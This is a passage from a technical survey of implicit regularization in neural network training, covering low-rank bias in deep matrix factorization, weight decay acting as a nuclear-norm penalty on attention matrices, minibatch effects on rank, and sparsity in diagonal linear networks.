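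The later saddles are also a conjecture in their work, supported by simulations. When they trained a four-layer network of width 100 to complete a 10×10 matrix of rank 3, the error on both known and hidden entries fell in steps, with three plateaus. So the general theorems establish how training acquires its first mode, while the evidence for later modes comes mainly from experiments and from problems with fully known targets.

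Li and colleagues also explain why three factors were so insensitive to the starting size. They prove that when deeper products start at a multiple of the identity, the early path approaches the greedy one much faster as the starting weights shrink. Deeper products therefore separate the modes well at starting sizes used in practice, while two factors need a very small start.

### Norm or rank

The greedy account led Li and colleagues to a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. They take a symmetric 4×4 matrix with six known entries. The first row has 1 in the third column and 100 in the fourth, the second row has 100 in the third column, and the other three known entries mirror these across the diagonal. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm, 400, has rank 2. Another completion has rank 1, but some of its filled-in entries are 10,000 and its nuclear norm is 20,002, about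 50 times the minimum. As the initialization shrinks, gradient flow on the factors converges to the rank-one completion.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives an example in which minimizing any norm conflicts with minimizing the effective rank. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the missing entry. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so no exact solution has rank 1, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as x grows. At x = 100, its singular values are about 100 and 0.01. Keeping a norm small requires x to stay bounded (the nuclear and Frobenius norms are smallest at x = 0), while minimizing the effective rank requires x to go to infinity.

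Balanced gradient flow drives x to infinity whenever the loss goes to zero and the product matrix starts with a positive determinant. The proof rests on the fact that this flow can't change the determinant's sign:

- A positive determinant means that x times the bottom-right entry exceeds the product of the other two entries.
- Training pushes those two entries toward 1 and the bottom-right entry toward 0.
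- When the bottom-right entry is down to 0.01, x must therefore be at least about 100.

For common random initializations, the starting determinant is positive half the time, and scaling down the initial weights does not change its sign. In practice, the growth of x is limited. In Razin and Cohen's experiments, all runs at first followed the same curve, with x rising as the loss fell, but they left it at different points. More depth, balanced factors, smaller steps and smaller initial weights all strengthened the effect.

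The opening example belongs to the same family. If the known bottom-right entry is ε instead of 0, the rank-one completion is x = 1/ε, which is 1 when ε = 1, 10 when ε = 0.1, and grows without bound as ε approaches 0. Razin and Cohen's general theorem covers all these cases, again if the starting determinant has the right sign. The 4×4 problem is still the cleaner refutation of the 2017 conjecture, because the conjecture applies only when training converges to a finite solution.

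Razin and Cohen concluded that rank is the more useful description, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, a longer 2024 text, takes the same view. They also found a similar preference for low rank in factorizations of tensors (arrays with more than two indices), which correspond to a type of nonlinear network. But training doesn't always minimize rank either. Arora and colleagues constructed a problem with commuting measurements in which training a deep factorization produces a matrix with two ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank 2. Changing two of the off-diagonal zeros to ones would give a rank-1 matrix that fits the same measurements.

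To see why, suppose only the two diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix are known, and both are 1. If the factors start at a small multiple of the identity, the off-diagonal entries receive no gradient, the two modes grow at the same speed, and training ends at the identity matrix. The four problems compare as follows, with question marks for missing entries.

| Problem | Smallest nuclear norm | Factors trained from a very small start |
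|---|---|---|
| Rows (1, 1) and (1, ?) | ? = 1, rank 1 | ? approaches 1, rank 1 |
| The 4×4 problem of Li and colleagues | Norm 400, rank 2 | Norm 20,002, rank 1 |
| Rows (?, 1) and (1, 0), positive starting determinant | ? = 0, rank 2 | ? grows without limit, effective rank approaches its minimum |
| Rows (1, ?) and (?, 1), factors starting at a multiple of the identity | Equal ? anywhere from −1 to 1, rank 1 or 2 | Both ? stay at 0, rank 2 |

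Greedy learning gives the right answer in the first three rows. The theorem of Li and colleagues doesn't apply to the fourth, because it requires a single direction that lowers the loss fastest, and in that row two directions tie. Greedy learning is therefore the best of the three descriptions. It is still only a heuristic for low rank, because it follows the direction that is currently steepest and doesn't search for the lowest rank that would fit.

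### Stopping early and reaching exact low rank

If the data determine the whole matrix, the product can be low-rank only partway through training. Chou and colleagues calculated when this happens for N factors that all start at α times the identity, a symmetric target with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, and ordinary gradient descent with a step size below an explicit limit. For a chosen rank L, they give two step counts. Training has nearly learned the top L eigenvalues by the first, and eigenvalue L + 1 is still tiny until the second. Between those steps, the product's effective rank is close to that of the target's best rank-L approximation, which keeps the L strongest modes and drops the others. The product is also close to that approximation, since its top L eigenvalues are near their targets and the rest are near zero.

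They tested the prediction on a 200×200 target with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, using two factors, α = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01. They defined effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, which gives 1, 1.5 and 1.6 for the best approximations of rank 1, 2 and 3. The effective rank rose in plateaus that matched the predicted intervals. By the learning curve for two factors, the three modes reach half their target values at roughly steps 58, 108 and 460. Training would therefore have to stop within a window of a few dozen steps to give the rank-one approximation, while the window for rank two lasts for hundreds.

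The window can also be empty, because when eigenvalues L and L + 1 are close together, mode L + 1 starts to rise before mode L has finished. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (Wang and Chou, 2026) derives conditions on the eigenvalues, the starting size and the step size that guarantee a window. It then perturbs the target, as measurement noise would. If the perturbation is small enough, a window survives with shifted end points. Within it, the effective rank stays close to that of the rank-L approximation of the clean target, with an error that depends explicitly on the size of the perturbation. This makes the result more relevant to real data, where noise gives almost every matrix full rank.

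When entries are missing, a fully trained product can still have low rank, but usually only approximately. Under gradient flow, a mode that starts above zero never reaches exactly zero in finite time, because it changes more slowly as it shrinks. In *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) completed a 100×100 matrix of rank 3 from 900 entries. After a million steps, the singular values of the ordinary factorization UUᵀ decayed rapidly, but with no sharp cutoff after the third. A smaller initialization made the decay steeper.

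They then trained the same matrix as UDUᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries, and rescaled U after any step that took its Frobenius norm above 1. This version reached rank 3 to numerical precision for every starting size and step size they tried. When they added noise to the entries, the rank was slightly higher than 3 but still exact to numerical precision. UDUᵀ can express the same matrices as UUᵀ, and Hou and colleagues prove that both methods have the same stationary points, so the difference comes from the path training takes. Their intuition is that a few columns of U grow first in the constrained version, and the rescaling then shrinks the others to numerical zero, but they don't prove that the final rank must be exact.

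### Classification with logistic loss

Training with squared error can end at finite weights, but logistic loss, the usual choice for two-class problems, has no minimum when a linear function can separate the classes. This loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the size of the network's output, counted as positive if the output has the correct sign and negative otherwise. Larger weights always reduce the loss further, so the weights grow forever during training.

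For deep linear networks with one output, Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove that every layer then approaches rank 1 relative to its size. Neighbouring layers also align, so that the output direction of one becomes the input direction of the next. The argument uses the conservation law for neighbouring factors:

1. The weights grow without limit, so the conserved difference between neighbours becomes negligible relative to them.
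2. The last layer has a single row, so its rank is 1.
3. The layer before it must then have nearly the same singular values and matching directions, which makes its rank nearly 1. The same holds for the layer before that, and so on down to the first.

In each layer, the largest singular value grows to infinity, while the sum of the squares of the others stays below a constant that depends on the starting weights. Relative to its overall size, each layer therefore approaches rank one even if the weaker modes do not shrink. The initial weights do not have to be small for the proof to hold. They only have to not be a stationary point and have a loss no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

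These rank-one layers do not make the learned function simpler. The network has one output, so its product matrix is a single row and would have rank 1 regardless. Ji and Telgarsky prove that the direction of this row converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary. A single layer trained by gradient descent converges to the same classifier, and in their experiments both a one-layer and a four-layer network did so. Here factorization changes the weights inside the network but not the final decision rule, whereas in matrix completion it changes the predictions.

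Part of the result carries over to nonlinear networks. In *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, Le and Jegelka (2022) consider ReLU networks with one output whose last few layers are linear. If the weights in these linear layers grow without limit and all weights in the network eventually stop changing sign, then the largest singular value of each linear layer accounts for at least a fixed share of that layer's Frobenius norm, determined by the architecture. The same reasoning fails for a full layer of ReLU units, because the conservation law for whole matrices holds there only among units that are active on every training example.

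ReLU layers can avoid low rank altogether. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) studies a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained to fit two examples with squared error. Without the ReLU, this architecture is the standard example of low-rank bias. The ReLU network has a solution with a rank-one first layer whenever the two input vectors point in different directions. But gradient flow from small initial weights never converges to such a solution if the angle between the input vectors is between 90 and 180 degrees and the two target vectors are not parallel. For an angle of 135 degrees, the paper's bound gives at least a 28% chance that the first layer ends up far from rank one by any reasonable measure, and its simulations suggest that the true chance is much higher.

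The same paper has positive results for sufficiently deep ReLU networks. If such a network fits its data with the smallest possible weights, or classifies it with the largest possible margin for weights of a given size, its layers have low rank on average. Plain gradient descent with squared error is not known to find the smallest weights, although weight decay encourages small weights.

### When the bias weakens and when it does harm

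Large starting weights remove the bias toward low rank. Jacot and colleagues study linear networks of hidden width w whose starting weights have variance w^(−γ), and let w grow. If γ is below 1, the network starts very close to an exact solution and far from every saddle. In the resulting lazy regime, depth adds no preference for low rank. If γ is above 1, the network starts near a saddle and can learn different modes at different times. Widening the network then lengthens the first plateau.

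Finite steps appear to matter less than the size of the starting weights. The theorems for missing data mostly assume infinitesimal steps, and Gunasekar and colleagues point out that finite steps leave the curved path their proof depends on. In practice, Arora and colleagues saw no noticeable change when they reduced the step size below 0.001, and Hou and colleagues found no clear relation between step size and the decay of the singular values. Both groups found that the size of the starting weights clearly affected two-factor solutions.

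The bias helps only if the true matrix has low rank. The experiments that measured recovery all used a low-rank true matrix, so they were very unlikely to show factorization doing worse than direct training. If the true value of w in the opening example were 0, the directly trained matrix would be exactly right and the factored one would be off by 1. The errors can be far larger than the data. If the true matrix in the 4×4 problem is the rank-two completion, where no entry exceeds 100, factored training predicts 10,000 for entries that should be 100. In Razin and Cohen's problem, continued training improves the fit to the known entries while the prediction for the missing one grows without bound.

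When the true matrix has many modes of similar strength, the greedy process can't separate them. If the data determine the matrix completely, the only drawback is that the weaker modes take a long time to learn. Otherwise, training can stop as soon as the known entries fit, when some of the true modes may still be missing.

The starting point can also prevent training from recovering part of the target. Chou and colleagues prove that if all factors start at the same positive multiple of the identity, training on a symmetric target converges to the target with every negative eigenvalue replaced by zero. This happens even though the product could represent the target exactly and the data include every entry. If one factor starts at a slightly smaller multiple than the others, training recovers the whole matrix.

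## How weight decay on the factors penalizes the rank of the product

Small starting weights bias training toward low rank without any penalty. Weight decay on the factors also favors low rank, but for a separate reason, and with two factors the starting weights hardly matter. With decay of strength λ, the penalty is λ/2 · ‖W‖² for a single matrix and λ/2 · (‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²) for two factors, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Pairs of factors with the same product can have different penalties, so training can lower the penalty without changing any output. The effective penalty on W is therefore the smallest penalty among all pairs whose product is W.

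### The cheapest pair of factors

The cheapest pair costs exactly the nuclear norm of W:

minimum of ½(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²) over all pairs with W2W1 = W  =  σ₁ + σ₂ + …

A single mode shows why. If two numbers a and b multiply to σ, then ½(a² + b²) = σ + ½(a − b)², which is smallest when a = b. For matrices, the proof that Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) give in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* has the same structure:

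1. Write W = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values on its diagonal and the columns of U and V are the output and input directions. The nuclear norm is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of UᵀWV, which equals the trace of (UᵀW2)(W1V).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this trace is at most ‖W2‖ · ‖W1‖.
3. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so no pair costs less than the nuclear norm.
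4. The pair W2 = U√S and W1 = √S Vᵀ reaches this bound, because each factor's squared norm is the sum of the singular values.

The pair in step 4 is balanced, with each mode split equally between the factors.

In the 2×2 example, with three known entries equal to 1 and a missing entry w, suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the decay is 0.01. A single matrix ends at w = 0 from any start, because only the decay acts on w. Two full-width factors end at w ≈ 0.98 from almost any start, and their product has rank exactly 1. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, point out that with two factors every local minimum of the penalized loss is global, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids the saddles. Without decay, the factored result depended on starting near zero.

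Weight decay and small initialization can also favour different solutions. On the 4×4 problem of Li and colleagues, training two factors from a tiny initialization finds a rank-one completion with nuclear norm 20,002. Weak decay eventually moves the factors from this completion toward one with higher rank and nuclear norm 400. In Razin and Cohen's problem, decay keeps the missing entry bounded but again raises the effective rank.

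### More than two factors

For L factors, the same minimization gives a different function of the singular values:

minimum of ½(‖W1‖² + … + ‖WL‖²)  =  (L/2) · (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

For one mode, the bound follows because the average of L positive numbers is at least their geometric mean. For matrices, the proof uses a version of Hölder's inequality for singular values instead of Cauchy–Schwarz, and balanced factors with singular values σ^(1/L) reach the bound. The smallest sum of squared weights that can produce W is called its representation cost. Wang and Jacot credit the formula to a 2021 paper on linear networks by Dai, Karzand and Srebro.

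The table compares two matrices with the same Frobenius norm, one with a single mode and one with two equal modes. It leaves out the constant L/2, which is the same for both.

| Number of factors | Singular values 1 and 0 | Singular values 0.707 and 0.707 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (W trained directly) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.68 |
| Limit of many factors | 1 | 2 |

Weight decay on a single matrix gives the same penalty whether a fixed Frobenius norm is concentrated in one mode or spread over two. With two factors, spreading that norm evenly over two modes raises the penalty by 41%, and with very many factors the penalty approaches a count of the nonzero modes. This convergence can be slow when the modes differ greatly in size. In the 4×4 problem, the rank-one completion doesn't have a smaller penalty than the rank-two completion of norm 400 until there are 14 factors.

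The form of the penalty also depends on the factors' structure. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) summarizes results showing that, among other linear networks, stacked convolutions favour maps that use few frequencies, while stacked diagonal matrices penalize individual entries, the elementwise counterpart of the rank penalty.

### One mode under weight decay

Take the loss ½(σ − s)² for a mode with target strength s. Decay on a single matrix adds ½λσ², and the minimum is at s/(1 + λ). Decay on two balanced factors adds λσ, and the minimum is at s − λ, or at zero if s is smaller than λ. A decay of 0.1 gives these final strengths:

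| Target s | One matrix | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.182 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 |

The single-matrix penalty pulls σ toward zero with force λσ, which weakens as σ shrinks, so every mode keeps the same fraction of its target. The factored penalty pulls with a constant force λ, so a mode disappears if the opposing force from the data loss is weaker than λ even at σ = 0. Kobayashi and colleagues checked this with two 5×5 factors and targets between 0.2 and 1. As they raised λ, the final singular values fell linearly, and each one reached zero when λ reached its target.

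Without decay, factored training only delays the weak modes that the data determine. With decay, modes below the threshold never arrive.

With three or more factors, decay can also shrink strong modes to zero. The data's pull on each factor is proportional to the product of the other factors, while decay's pull is proportional to the factor itself, so decay is always stronger near zero. With three balanced factors, a decay of 0.1 and a target of 1, the mode settles near 0.90 if it starts above about 0.001 but shrinks to zero if it starts lower. With the same decay, a mode with a target below about 0.31 shrinks to zero wherever it starts. The tiny starting weights that strengthen the low-rank bias without decay can therefore stop a deeper product from learning anything when decay is added.

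For whole matrices, this produces local minima of different ranks, and training can settle in one with a higher rank than necessary. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, analyse this in a classifier that ends in several linear layers. They treat the features entering those layers as free parameters, so the features become another factor. Trained classifiers often show neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink to a point and the class points lie equally far apart. With ten classes, the matrix of output scores then has rank 9, whereas their construction separates the classes with rank 5.

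Garrod and Keating prove that with three factors and at least six classes, neural collapse is never the global minimum of the penalized loss. Yet training often ended at a collapsed solution, especially in wide networks with weak decay. They prove that some collapsed solutions have no direction of negative curvature when decay is weak enough. They also show that in wide networks the collapsed solutions form a larger family than the low-rank ones, and suggest this as a heuristic explanation for why training finds them so often. A deeper product has a penalty closer to rank, but gradient descent is less certain to minimize it.

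### How soon the penalty takes effect

The nuclear norm equals the decay penalty only when the factors are balanced, and decay gradually balances them. Gradient flow alone would conserve the imbalance W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ, but decay shrinks each factor at rate λ, so the imbalance at time t is its starting value times e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.1, it falls to 1% of its starting value after 23 units of time.

Kobayashi and colleagues use this to prove that the gap between the decay penalty and λ times the nuclear norm shrinks exponentially. The theorem holds for any differentiable loss as long as the factors stay bounded. It doesn't require training to converge, which matters for language models because their training usually stops before the weights settle. It also covers bottlenecks such as the head dimension in attention, where decay can lower the rank below the limit the architecture sets.

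However, the theorem concerns the form of the penalty, and weak modes can take longer to disappear than the imbalance does. At λ = 0.1, the imbalance shrinks a hundredfold in 23 units of time, while a small mode with a target of 0.05 shrinks only tenfold. A mode whose target is just below λ takes much longer. The penalty can therefore keep falling long after a network has fitted its data, which matters in grokking.

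Large models are mostly trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies decay separately from the gradient. At each step, decay shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and λ = 0.1, decay alone would take about 10,000 steps to reduce the imbalance by a factor of e. The exact exponential law no longer holds under AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues show only that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW's resting points match those of a loss with an ordinary squared penalty of a different strength.

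### The rank of attention matrices

This theory applies to two products in attention, the query-key product W_KᵀW_Q and the value-output product W_OW_V. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the pseudo-rank of each, which is the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of the sum of all of them. To isolate the effect, they varied weight decay in the attention layers and kept it fixed elsewhere.

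The smallest experiment used a two-layer attention-only transformer. Its input was 20 pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and it had to output that token's partner. Under AdamW, the imbalance between the factors shrank faster with stronger decay, and both products lost rank. The same dependence on decay appeared in language models with 125 million parameters, trained on the Pile text collection with the GPT-3 recipe, and in an image transformer trained on ImageNet. In both, a decay of 0.1, the value reported for GPT-3 and LLaMA 2, gave noticeably lower rank than no decay.

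They also found that in the released LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the query and key factors have nearly matching row norms, as do the value and output factors, and the decay penalty almost equals the nuclear norm for both products. This supports the claim that decay acts as a nuclear-norm penalty in a large model, but they couldn't measure how much rank the penalty removed because they had no LLaMA 2 trained without decay for comparison.

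According to the paper, low rank can damage language modelling, but the measured effect is small. The table gives the perplexity of the 125-million-parameter models on test text after 10 billion training tokens, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Feed-forward layers sit between attention layers and process each token separately.

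| Decay on feed-forward layers | No attention decay | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 was best at all five feed-forward settings that Kobayashi and colleagues tried. Increasing it to 0.25 raised perplexity by 0.03 to 0.12 points, to roughly the level reached with no attention decay. Decay on the feed-forward layers mattered more, improving perplexity by about 0.4. The experiment can't show that rank caused the increase at 0.25, because stronger decay also shrinks the surviving modes and changes the size of each step relative to the weights.

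A later study at larger scale found much less rank reduction at the default setting. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied how weight decay during pretraining affects a model's ability to learn from fine-tuning. They pretrained Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters on 20 or 140 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks covering reasoning, language understanding and safety.

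For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they tracked the pseudo-rank in layers 5 and 15:

- At the default decay of 0.1, both products stayed close to full rank, meaning the limit set by the head dimension. The fully trained, released OLMo-2 model of this size also has nearly full-rank attention products.
- A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product.
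- The value-output product was still close to full rank at 1.0. In the Llama-2 models its rank hardly moved up to that value and then collapsed, together with a large drop in performance.

Both studies found that more decay means lower rank, as the theory predicts, but their results differ on whether the usual setting is strong enough to matter. The studies also differ in model size, architecture and data, and Kobayashi and colleagues changed the decay only in attention. No experiment has shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results. The one-mode calculation is compatible with either result, because decay removes a mode only when the data support it more weakly than the penalty opposes it. A head has few modes, and a model may need nearly all of them. For billion-parameter models, the newer measurements are the better guide, so it would be wrong to assume that default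 decay makes their attention low-rank.

Models with lower rank were not generally worse either. At 20 tokens per parameter, weight decay between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest pretraining loss, and 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. At 140 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss (2.609, compared with 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0), but the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did better after fine-tuning.

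Han and colleagues conjecture that a lower-rank query-key product may keep a model from fitting noise in its pretraining data. Stronger weight decay also made sentiment and topic easier to read from the models' internal vectors with a linear classifier, and it narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. Either change could explain the better fine-tuning results, even if the lower rank had no effect.

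### Averaging over factors

The nuclear norm comes from choosing, for each product, the pair of factors with the smallest weight-decay penalty. A Bayesian calculation instead gives the probability of a product when its factors are random, by adding up the contributions of all pairs that produce it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses one merged query-key matrix in its theory of how a head learns to copy the preceding token. An appendix uses the Bayesian calculation to work out what this merging leaves out.

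They give the entries of W_Q and W_K independent Gaussian distributions with variances g_Q/D and g_K/D, where D is the model's width. The negative logarithm of the product's probability then acts as a penalty. Apart from constants, each mode contributes

(d_k/2) · [√(1 + x²) − 1 − ln((1 + √(1 + x²))/2)], with x = σ/σ\*

where d_k is the key dimension (the head dimension) and σ\* = d_k√(g_Kg_Q)/(2D) is a crossover strength. Well below σ\*, the penalty is proportional to σ², like decay on a merged matrix. Well above it, the penalty is nearly proportional to σ, like the nuclear norm. Doubling a mode from 0.1σ\* to 0.2σ\* multiplies its penalty by 4.0, whereas doubling it from 10σ\* to 20σ\* multiplies it by only 2.3.

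The quadratic part of the penalty arises because each entry of W_KᵀW_Q is a sum of d_k independent products of random numbers. When d_k is large, such sums are approximately Gaussian, and a Gaussian distribution on the merged matrix corresponds to an ordinary squared penalty.

Whether the quadratic or the nuclear-norm part of the penalty matters depends on the size of typical singular values. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a typical value is about 2√(D/d_k) times σ\*, regardless of the variances. If the key dimension d_k far exceeds the model's width D, typical modes lie in the quadratic region, and merging the two factors hardly changes the penalty. If the two dimensions are equal, typical modes lie near the crossover. Language models have key dimensions far below their width, so their typical modes lie well inside the nuclear-norm region.

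If only the attention scores matter, merging can be harmless under a different condition. Lavie and colleagues find that separate and merged matrices give the same distribution of scores when the width and the key dimension are both much larger than the sequence length. This condition fits small theoretical models better than language models, whose sequences are usually far longer than their key dimension.

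The Bayesian penalty is consistent with the nuclear-norm identity because it applies to training with weight decay and enough random noise to sample many pairs of factors. As the noise goes to zero, training again minimizes the ordinary decay penalty. The Bayesian penalty also doesn't describe the path of training. A product with a very large key dimension can have an almost quadratic penalty and still learn its modes one at a time from a small initialization.

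### Low-rank gradients and minibatch noise

Weight decay can also give individual weight matrices low rank, whether or not they belong to a product. When training with decay reaches a stationary point, the gradients of the loss and the decay term cancel, so λ times each matrix equals minus its loss gradient. The matrix therefore has the same rank as its loss gradient.

In a deep linear network with one output, every layer's gradient has rank 1. In *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026) conclude that with weight decay, all the weight matrices have rank exactly 1 at any nonzero stationary point. Ji and Telgarsky had found this without weight decay, but only in the limit as the weights grow without bound. Here too, the low rank of the layers does not make the learned function simpler.

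For ReLU networks the guarantee is much weaker. At a nonzero global minimum of the penalized logistic loss, the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm is at least √λ on average across layers. With λ = 0.01 the bound is 0.1, which is the ratio for a matrix with 100 equal nonzero singular values.

Minibatch training estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, show how this limits rank even before training comes to rest:

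1. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank at most 1, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B.
2. Decay shrinks the contribution of old weights at every step. After n steps, the matrix is mostly a weighted sum of the last n gradients, which has rank at most nB.
3. The number of steps that count is inversely proportional to the learning rate μ times λ. Up to a relative error ε, the rank is therefore at most B · ln(2/ε)/(2μλ).

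The bound predicts lower rank with smaller batches, larger steps or stronger decay, and no such effect without decay. Experiments with several image classifiers, including the convolutional network ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, matched these predictions. When Galanti and colleagues switched decay off, batch size hardly changed the rank. Smaller batches also gave somewhat better test accuracy, but the researchers judge that low rank has only a marginal effect on generalization.

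The bound is loose. For a network of width 10,000 with batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.008, it allows a rank of about 7,100 at a relative error of 0.3. In layers that process many positions of each example, the bound grows with the number of positions, so it is too loose to be useful for a large transformer trained on long sequences.

With full-batch training and squared error, weight decay shrank the modes of a single matrix without reducing its rank. With small batches, a single matrix can lose rank too, so low rank after small-batch training isn't by itself evidence of factorization.

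In products of three or more factors, minibatch noise can also move training from one local minimum to another. Wang and Jacot study matrix completion with weight decay, where each step uses one randomly chosen known entry. A long run of steps may by chance draw entries from only a few columns, while decay shrinks the weights used for the other columns. Once a mode is small enough, later samples can't make it grow back. Wang and Jacot prove that for small enough decay and learning rate, training always has a positive probability of jumping to a lower rank and zero probability of jumping back.

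On a 2×2 matrix completion problem, a three-factor network trained with weight decay 0.1 and learning rate 0.2 jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Copies taken after the jump and trained further with weak decay recovered the missing entry, but copies taken before the jump did not. On a related problem, all five four-factor networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-factor networks did.

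The theorem doesn't show that these jumps reliably find the right rank. Wang and Jacot note that the expected wait can be extremely long, and that the proof relies on drawing entries independently, whereas practical training shuffles the data and uses every example once per pass. If the process runs long enough, the product also ends up close to rank 1, even when the data require a higher rank.

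## Elementwise products and the bias toward sparse weights

Training favours solutions with few modes when a matrix is factored, and solutions with few nonzero weights when each weight is its own product of scalars. The simplest example of the second case is the diagonal linear network, which predicts y = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d and writes each weight as wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. It is a deep linear network with diagonal matrices, followed by a sum. It can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, so if the two reach different weights from the same data, the cause is the parameterization or the starting point.

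The singular values of a diagonal matrix are the absolute values of its diagonal entries, so sparse weights correspond to low rank, and the sum of absolute weights corresponds to the nuclear norm. The singular vectors of a diagonal matrix stay fixed along the coordinate axes, however, which makes the model simple enough to solve exactly.

### Why large weights grow faster than small ones

Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ. Under gradient flow, uᵢ changes at the rate −vᵢgᵢ and vᵢ at the rate −uᵢgᵢ, so their product changes at

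dwᵢ/dt = −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ

If the two factors have equal size, the multiplier is 2|wᵢ|. This gives the one-mode equation for two factors, with a weight in place of the singular value. Under the same gradient, a weight of 0.5 moves fifty times as fast as a weight of 0.01.

A product of equal-sized factors can never change sign or leave zero. Theorists therefore often write wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and start both numbers at the same α. The weight then starts at exactly zero and can move either way. Since u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v), this is still a product of two numbers, which start at 2α and 0. Training keeps uᵢvᵢ equal to α², and the weight changes at

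dwᵢ/dt = −4√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) · gᵢ

The multiplier is 8α² at zero and close to 4|wᵢ| once the weight is much larger than α².

### Training as mirror descent

Dividing the last equation by the square root shows that the transformed weight arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) changes at the rate −4gᵢ. Training the factors therefore amounts to mirror descent, which transforms each weight, takes an ordinary gradient step on the result and transforms back. The transformation is nearly linear for weights much smaller than α², so a step adds to the weight as usual, but it is nearly logarithmic for much larger weights, so a step multiplies them.

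Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, used this transformation to find which exact solution training reaches with squared error:

1. The gradient with respect to w is always a weighted sum of the training inputs.
2. The transformed weights start at zero, so they are always a weighted sum of the training inputs too.
3. Take a convex function Q whose derivative with respect to each weight is arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²). Among the exact solutions, Q is smallest at the one where its gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, which is the condition in step 2.

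If training fits the data exactly, it therefore ends at the exact solution with the smallest Q. Each weight contributes α²q(wᵢ/α²) to Q, where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, while for large z it grows like |z| ln|z|. A large α therefore selects the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. As α shrinks to zero, the selected solution approaches the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values.

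### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose the only training example has input (2, 1) and output 2, so every solution of 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it exactly. The transformed weights stay in the ratio 2 to 1, so the final weights are 2α² sinh(2k) and 2α² sinh(k), where k is the number for which they satisfy this equation. All the models below start at w = (0, 0) and end with zero training error.

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
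|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained directly | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| u² − v², α = 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 0.800 | 1.197 |
| u² − v², α = 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 0.915 | 1.048 |
| u² − v², α = 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1.005 |
| Limit as α goes to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first input has the larger coefficient, so w₁ always receives twice the gradient of w₂. In direct training, w₁ ends up twice as large as w₂. In the factored model initialized near zero, both weights grow exponentially, but w₁ grows at twice the rate, so it fits the data while w₂ is still close to zero.

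The initialization must be far smaller when two inputs are almost equally useful. If the input is (1.1, 1) and the output is 1.1, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is again (1, 0), but getting w₂ down to 0.01 now requires an α of about 10⁻¹¹. With three factors (w = u³ − v³), an α of only about 0.02 is enough, according to the corresponding formula of Woodworth and colleagues. They prove that, in general, two factors can need an exponentially small initialization, whereas a polynomially small one is enough for three or more. They suggest this may explain why depth helped in the matrix completion experiments of Arora and colleagues.

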